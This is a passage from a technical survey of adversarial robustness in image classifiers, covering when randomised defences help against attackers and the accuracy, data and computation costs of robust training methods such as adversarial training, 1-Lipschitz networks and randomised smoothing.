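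The comparison with earlier work has the same weakness. The previous best result under AutoAttack's random mode was 71.29%, for diffusion purification. Later attacks reduced the accuracy of this type of defence to about 46%, so a higher score under random mode does not show that the new network is more robust. The oscillators can also start from fixed states, so a useful next test would be to run the standard AutoAttack on that version. Another would be to attack the random version with the score-based loss and running averages that worked against random transformations.

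## Deciding whether to keep the noise at prediction time

An attacker who knows everything about a randomised classifier still can't know which draw of the noise will decide the answer. This uncertainty can protect an image if the attacker gets only one attempt, and it slows down an attacker who must learn about the network by querying it. The randomness becomes a weakness when the attacker can submit the same image again. Much of the robustness measured in randomised classifiers remains when the random numbers are fixed in advance.

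### When a random choice helps

Suppose classifiers A and B both label a picture of a cat correctly. One small perturbation makes A label it "dog" and another makes B do so, but no allowed perturbation makes both misclassify it. On this picture, each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 0%. If the system instead tosses a coin to choose A or B after the attacker submits the picture, the label is right at least half the time. Unequal odds would be worse, because the attacker would target the classifier more likely to be chosen.

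Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure this advantage with the "matching penny gap". For each image, the gap is the share of the mixture that an attacker can fool using a different perturbation for each classifier, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In the example, the gap is 100% − 50% = 50%. They prove that a mixture's error under attack equals its members' average error under attack minus the average gap. If the average gap is zero, the mixture is no better than its best member.

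*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows that drawing one network at random is never less robust than using the worst network in the ensemble. Averaging the networks' scores can be. Suppose that, under attack, network A has a margin of −3 on one image and 1 on another, while network B has the reverse. Each network gets one image right, and so does a random choice on average. The averaged margin is −1 on both images, so the averaged ensemble gets both wrong.

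### A game between classifier and attacker

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat attack and defence in two-class classification as a game. The defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to change each image. A small penalty for changing images discourages pointless changes.

They prove that no pairing of a fixed classifier with a fixed attack is stable. The best attack moves every cat near the boundary to the dog side. This leaves a strip with no cats in it, so the classifier does better to label that strip "dog". Once it does, a different attack becomes best. They also prove that choosing at random between a fixed classifier and the classifier that does best against the attack on it lowers the error, provided the original is chosen often enough. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples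 Game* (2021) later showed that a stable solution exists if the classifier may be random.

Pinot and colleagues tested a random mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially and the second on adversarial images made against the first. The mixture chose the first network with probability 80%. Under perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.8, it had 53% accuracy, compared with 35% for a single adversarially trained network.

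The 53% is probably too high. An attacker could ignore the other network and use the attack that reduced the adversarially trained one to 35%. Even if the other network then classified every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 100% = 48%. This assumes that the adversarially trained network in the mixture was as robust as the one in the comparison. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that random ensembles have turned out more vulnerable than first claimed, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* calls for better ways to train them.

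### A bound from the injected noise

In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) studied noise inside a single network. Their theory covers noise drawn from the exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. With such noise, a small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy values only slightly, and the later layers cannot enlarge that difference.

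For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the pixels and a perturbation of length a, one measure of this difference is at most D = a²/(2σ²). An attack can then lower the accuracy of a single noisy pass by at most

1 − e^(−D) · E(e^(−H)).

Here E is the average over images and H is the entropy of the predicted label, which is zero if every pass gives the same label. More noise reduces D but usually increases H, so the formula expresses a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

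The bound is loose. Suppose a and σ are both 0.25, 90% of noisy passes give the correct label, and the rest all give the same wrong label. D is then 0.5 and H is 0.33, so the bound allows accuracy to fall from 90% to 34%. The calculation behind smoothing certificates shows that it can't fall below 61%. Even for a perturbation of length zero, the bound allows a drop of 28 percentage points.

In their experiments, noise of about 0.25 on the usual pixel scale gave 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack of size about 0.03, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. But the same attack left an undefended network with 38.4% accuracy, whereas a strong attack would have reduced it to nearly 0%. The researchers averaged gradients over 80 noise draws and acknowledge that using many more would weaken their results.

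### Why two classes do not need randomness

For two classes, the 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proves that some fixed classifier is always at least as robust as any given random one. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat". The fixed classifier answers "cat" whenever h(x) is above a threshold t. The argument has three steps:

1. Drawing t at random between 0 and 1 recreates the random classifier, because h(x) is above t with probability h(x).
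2. To attack a picture of a dog, the attacker raises h as far as possible. The perturbation that does this crosses every threshold that any allowed perturbation can cross, so it is the best attack against all thresholds at once. For a cat, the attacker lowers h instead.
3. The random classifier's robust accuracy is therefore the average over all thresholds, and at least one threshold must do as well as the average.

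Two fixed rules can combine classifiers A and B. The "either" rule answers "cat" if at least one of them does, and the "both" rule answers "cat" only if they both do. Suppose every image is like the cat in the first example, with one perturbation that fools A and another that fools B, but none that fools both. The "either" rule then protects every cat but no dog, so if 60% of the images are cats, its robust accuracy is 60%. The "both" rule protects only the dogs, which gives 40%. The coin toss gives 50%, the average of the two.

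When the noise is added to the pixels, the fixed classifier is a smoothed classifier whose threshold can be adjusted instead of being set at one half. In a two-class problem, an engineer can therefore average over many random passes instead of using a single one, and tune the threshold.

A random mixture can still beat every classifier in a restricted family. In a four-point example from the same paper, no linear classifier has a robust accuracy above 67%, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers reaches 75%. A fixed classifier can match the mixture, but it has to be nonlinear.

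### More than two classes

The threshold argument fails with three or more classes, because a single number no longer describes the random answer. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five images in a ring, each from a different class. An attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point, but can never move three images to the same point.

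A fixed classifier has to give each shared point one label, so it can protect at most one image in each neighbouring pair. In a ring of five, it can protect at most two images, or 40%. A random classifier can give each shared point either of its two possible labels with equal probability, which protects every image with probability 50%. In a ring of four, a fixed classifier can already protect two images, or 50%, so randomness doesn't help.

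The researchers represent such conflicts as a network of links between images. Randomness can help only if this network contains certain structures, such as a ring of more than three images with no links across it. They construct cases in which the gain from randomness approaches 50 percentage points.

The theory applies only when images from different classes are within twice the attack size of each other. For an attack size of 8/255, this means that no pixel value can differ by more than 16/255 between the two images. Photographs of different objects are rarely this similar, so the limits of what engineers can train probably matter more for photographs than these conflicts do.

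The results for and against randomness are compatible because they make different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Can a random classifier beat every fixed one? |
|---|---|
| Fixed classifiers come from a restricted family | Sometimes |
| Two classes, any fixed classifier allowed | No |
| Two classes, with a penalty for moving images | Yes |
| Three or more classes, any fixed classifier allowed | Sometimes |

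All four cases judge a random classifier by its average accuracy when the attacker submits one image and cannot predict the draw.

### What remains when the random numbers are fixed

If a network gives the same answer for every draw of the noise, the noise can't protect it. Gao and colleagues tested this by further training an Imagenette classifier on images with the defence's random changes. Training with up to six of BaRT's transformations raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks at 8/255 then succeeded on almost every image. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, it was nearly impossible to make the network give a chosen wrong answer before the extra training, and much easier afterwards.

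In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured the contribution of randomness by reusing the same random numbers for every prediction. For randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, fixed and fresh noise gave the same accuracy under PGD attacks once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input.

The result was different for DiffPure, the diffusion purification defence, which had 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Later attacks lowered its accuracy with fresh noise to about 46%, so the earlier figures are useful only for comparison with each other. The 21-point drop with a single pattern suggests that keeping the noise secret can matter a great deal when the answer depends on one draw, while the smoothing result suggests that it matters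 much less when the classifier averages several.

### Attackers who can try again

If a classifier with random noise at prediction time labels an adversarial image correctly with probability p, it labels the image correctly in all N independent attempts with probability pᴺ. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A fixed classifier gives the same answer all ten times. An attack that succeeds half the time, as against the coin toss between A and B, reaches 97% in five attempts.

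An attacker with unlimited attempts can choose a perturbation that fools one member of a random ensemble and resubmit the image until the system draws that member. An image is then safe only if no perturbation can fool any member, so the ensemble can be no more robust than its least robust member. If the attacker has only one attempt, the ensemble is at least as robust as that member.

Averaging only partly solves the problem, because an attack that lowers each pass's chance of being right to just over half still makes the vote nearly random. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing with fresh noise was less robust to repeated attempts than the fixed version, even with 100 copies per prediction.

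Engineers can stop retries from helping an attacker by drawing the random numbers once and reusing them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that with enough fixed draws, the error of their majority vote under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that of the original random classifier. The two errors can differ because a fixed vote can fail on images that the random classifier gets right only about half the time. The number of draws has to grow with the logarithm of the number of perturbations available to the attacker. For 8-bit CIFAR-10 images and perturbations of up to 8/255, that logarithm can be as large as 8,700, so the proof may require thousands of passes per prediction. The experiments with fixed noise suggest that far fewer are often enough.

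Lucas and colleagues point out that if the noise draws in randomised smoothing are fixed and the attacker knows them, the certificate no longer holds, because the attacker can look for a perturbation that exploits those draws.

### Attackers who see only the outputs

Small noise is more useful when an attacker doesn't have the network's weights and has to estimate slopes from its scores. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, disturb these estimates by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every query. Small noise also hinders attackers who see only the predicted label, because they search close to the decision boundary, where even small noise can change that label (*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, 2021).

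The protection depends on r, the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's own steps. Qin and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with (r + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times as high when r is 1, 15 times as high when r is 2 and 65 times as high when r is 5.

These are bounds, and real attacks can do much better. When the noise and the steps were both 0.01 in size, an attack called NES almost never failed. Attackers can also take larger steps to outweigh the noise, but this makes their slope estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. For the Square attack, increasing the size of the squares from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

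Fine-tuning the network on noisy images limits the loss of clean accuracy, so the defender can use stronger noise. Adding noise to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under the Square attack by up to 23.1%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

Attackers can recover part of this loss by averaging repeated queries. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, but the Square attack with averaging succeeded almost 80% of the time against an earlier noise-based defence, which suggests otherwise. Averaging does use up queries. If a service allows 10,000 queries and the attacker submits each image 25 times, the search can try only 400 different images.

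A single noisy pass per query slows query-based attacks better than averaging several passes, because the averaging also helps the attacker. A single pass also adds almost no computation. Noise does not slow down an attacker who builds adversarial images on a substitute network, because that search needs no queries to the target. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out which random changes a service applies and average over them locally. Input noise is therefore most useful for a service that limits queries and already has a robust network.

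### Answers that vary between runs

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* argues that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. Otherwise, someone who appeals against a decision could get a different answer by submitting the same data again.

Varying answers also make errors harder to find. If a classifier gets an image wrong in 10% of runs, an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the answer differs after a change to the network, the difference may come from the change or only from a new draw of the noise.

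A fixed classifier also allows some tests that are difficult with a random one. Lucas and colleagues choose a slice of the input space with one to six dimensions, check a grid of points in it for errors, and then run PGD in the same slice. If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. On an undefended network, the grid found 98% of the images known to be vulnerable, and PGD with ten restarts found all of them. On a network defended by k-winners-take-all, the grid found 95% and PGD only 86%.

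Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any random defence. If the deployed classifier has to stay random, the engineer can record the random seed with each prediction so that others can reproduce the result. The seeds have to stay secret until the system has used them, because an attacker who can predict them can treat the network as fixed.

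## Counting the cost in accuracy, data and computation

Robust networks usually classify fewer clean images correctly than ordinary networks do, and they need more training data and computation. Researchers disagree about whether the lost accuracy is unavoidable. On standard image datasets, the main obstacle to avoiding it seems to be a shortage of training images, rather than a conflict between accuracy and robustness inherent in the images.

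### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same architecture would be after ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table includes only models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy after ordinary training.

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Models | Average loss of clean accuracy | Range |
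|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ size 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ size 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | −0.4 to 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ size 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |

These are rough estimates, because the ordinary accuracies come from papers with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were trained on extra data, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is.

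The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of the day. By 2024, the gap was under 14 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest gap was 4.3 points, achieved by a model that combines a robust network with a non-robust one.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

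*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which points to the correct class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the correct class.

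Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03. One alone is almost useless, but their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 hardly changes the strong feature but shifts the mean of the average to −0.03, so its sign is then correct only 0.1% of the time.

The conflict follows from what the classifier sees:

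1. An attacked cat usually has a strong feature that points to "cat" and weak features that look like a dog's.
2. An unattacked dog with a misleading strong feature looks the same, so the classifier has to treat the two alike.
3. Attacked cats of this kind are 19 times as common among cats as such dogs are among dogs (95% against 5%). Every 19 points of robust accuracy therefore cost at least one point of clean accuracy.

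A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not raise these limits, because they come from the data distribution. The argument relies on the attacker being able to make one class's weak features indistinguishable from the other's, which may not be possible with photographs.

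### Why real images may allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Twice the usual attack size |
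|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| House numbers | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

An attacker can move two images to the same point only if they are at most twice the attack size apart. In all four datasets, images of different classes are farther apart than that.

Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. For each class, the classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class and divides it by r to get a score. It then picks the class with the lowest score. An image of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. The scores change at a rate of at most 1/r, so moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, and "cat" still has the lowest. For the CIFAR-10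 training images, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

This is consistent with the cat-and-dog example, because the two classes in that example overlap. But the proof uses a classifier defined from every possible member of each class, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists for those images, but not how to learn it from a limited training set. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout to two of the methods narrowed the gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy, which suggests that the training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy.

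### Where 1-Lipschitz networks lose accuracy

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) traces much of the accuracy lost in 1-Lipschitz networks to the training objective. A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself lower clean accuracy, as long as the 1-Lipschitz layers can represent a rescaled version of the original classifier, because rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the predictions.

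In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) tested the effect of the objective by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10. The loss divides the scores by the sum of their standard deviation and a constant t, then applies cross-entropy with an offset.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

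With t = 0, shrinking all the scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can classify images correctly with margins too small to certify anything. Raising t to 0.1 makes small scores increase the loss, so the network has to produce wider margins. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

The networks were also large enough to fit the training images robustly. After 3,000 passes without data augmentation, a fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. This contradicts the view in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data is generally the harder part.

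Network size could still become a limit with more data. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy labels very closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(nd/p), where d is the number of input values and inputs have a length of about 1. Quadrupling the parameters halves this lower bound, and quadrupling the training set doubles it. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the inputs spread out in many directions, as Gaussian noise does, and that the weights are not enormous. A smooth fit needs enough parameters to satisfy this bound, but a network with that many parameters can still be steep.

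### Unequal losses between classes

A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large drop in one class. If a ten-class network loses one point on each of nine classes and 41 points on the tenth, its average falls by only five points. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes research in which the accuracy and robustness of adversarially trained networks varied considerably between classes. Reweighting the classes in the training loss lowered overall performance.

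Randomised smoothing can cause similar differences because of the shape of the classes' regions. It leaves a flat boundary between two classes in place but can move a curved one. Suppose a network assigns one class to a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and another class to everything outside it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a length of about 13.9, so almost every noisy copy of an image at the centre of the ball lands outside, and the first class never wins the vote.

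*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes how smoothing can shrink the regions of some classes and so widen the accuracy gaps between classes. Training with noise can enlarge a shrunken region again, but only by taking space from the class around it. Engineers should therefore compare clean and certified accuracy for each class before and after smoothing, especially if errors in one class are more serious than in the others.

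### Why robust classification needs more data

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which a perfect robust classifier exists but no method can learn it from a realistic amount of data. Each input has many strong features, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the strong features, and the sign of the tiny feature also gives the label.

An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and be right every time. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule that maps the strong features to the label. 22 strong features have about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The classifier can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%. Each additional strong feature doubles the number of combinations.

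CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation. Components 513 to 3,072 account for only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only these reached 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 components account for 0.02%, and an ordinary network given only those still reached 39%. However, their variation was too small for any robust classification, even of the training images.

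When only the 16 largest components and those from 513 onwards were kept, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached 35% certified accuracy. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that robust networks have to ignore.

The amount of training data had a large effect. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total computation constant by making more passes through the smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about five percentage points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less, and its gains levelled off.

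### What generated images add

Diffusion models can produce extra training images in the style of an existing dataset. The table compares Lai and colleagues' BRONet and the 256-million-parameter version of *LipNeXt*, each trained with and without such images.

| Network and training data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
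| BRONet, CIFAR-10 plus 4 million images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 plus 1 million images | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| BRONet, ImageNet plus 2 million images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |

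Generated images raised both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose most at the larger radius. The extra data also made larger networks worthwhile. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, whereas enlarging LipNeXt without generated images had eventually lowered its certified accuracy.

Adding four million images makes the CIFAR-10 training set about 81 times as large, or more than six doublings. BRONet gained 7.7 points at 36/255, whereas five points per doubling would have given it over 30. That rate cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains diminish when the network stays the same size, and suggest that generated images may be less useful than real ones.

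Generated images can also bring in information from outside the original dataset. One earlier network with 78.1% certified accuracy used generated images filtered by a model trained on 940 million images. A result that uses such data is not directly comparable with one based only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

### How far adversarial training can scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much adversarial training improves with more data and larger networks. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

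loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. Better generated images lower both B and E.

The fitted formulas predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. These estimates extrapolate from the training methods of 2024, so a more efficient method could change them considerably.

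Their best network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The best result in Bunzel's July 2026 survey, 75.28%, is only 1.6 points higher, which fits the prediction of slow progress.

Part of the limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some looked like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. Three people are too few to estimate human accuracy precisely, but 100% is probably the wrong target for perturbations of up to 8/255.

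This doesn't conflict with the distances Yang and colleagues measured. Their classifier would still label an altered picture of a horse as a horse, because the picture remains closer to the original than to any picture of another class, even if a person now sees something else.

The formulas also help choose a network size. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters was about one point more robust than the previous best, which had 267 million. A network half the predicted optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and each later prediction takes less computation. For a heavily used classifier, it makes sense to train a smaller network on more images.

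### Comparing the computation

The table brings together costs and clean accuracies from the experiments described so far. Training costs are relative to ordinary training unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Training cost | Passes per prediction | Clean accuracy | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 2.5 times | 1 | 77.8% (ImageNet) | Accuracy under attack |
| Adversarial training | 4 times with three attack steps, 9 times with ten | 1 | 77.2% (ImageNet) | Accuracy under attack |
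| 1-Lipschitz network | Depends on the layer; 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100s for the largest LipNeXt | 1 | 57.0% (ImageNet) | Proof |
| Random self-ensemble | About the same | 10 to 50 | 86.1% (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy under attack, with gradients averaged over the noise |
| Randomised smoothing | About the same with noise alone, more with adversarial training | About 100, or 10,000 to 100,000 with a certificate | 67% (ImageNet, noise of 0.25) | Proof with a small chance of error |

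Only the clean accuracies for the gradient penalty and adversarial training are directly comparable, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started both from the same network, which had 84.2% clean accuracy. The other rows differ in architecture, and the self-ensemble row also differs in dataset. Smoothing reached 82.8% on ImageNet with a diffusion denoiser and extra training data.

Smoothing also takes so much computation that most researchers certify at most 1,000 test images, according to *LipNeXt*. A certified accuracy of 50% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so smaller differences between two methods may be due to chance.

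Which method takes the least computation overall depends on how many predictions the network will make. Suppose ordinary training goes through 50,000 images 200 times, and each training step on an image takes as much computation as three predictions. Training then takes as much computation as 30 million predictions, and adversarial training with ten attack steps adds the equivalent of another 240 million. A self-ensemble that averages ten passes per prediction adds the same amount after about 27 million images, and one that averages 50 passes adds it after about 5 million. Smoothing with 100,000 passes per certificate adds it after 2,400 certificates.
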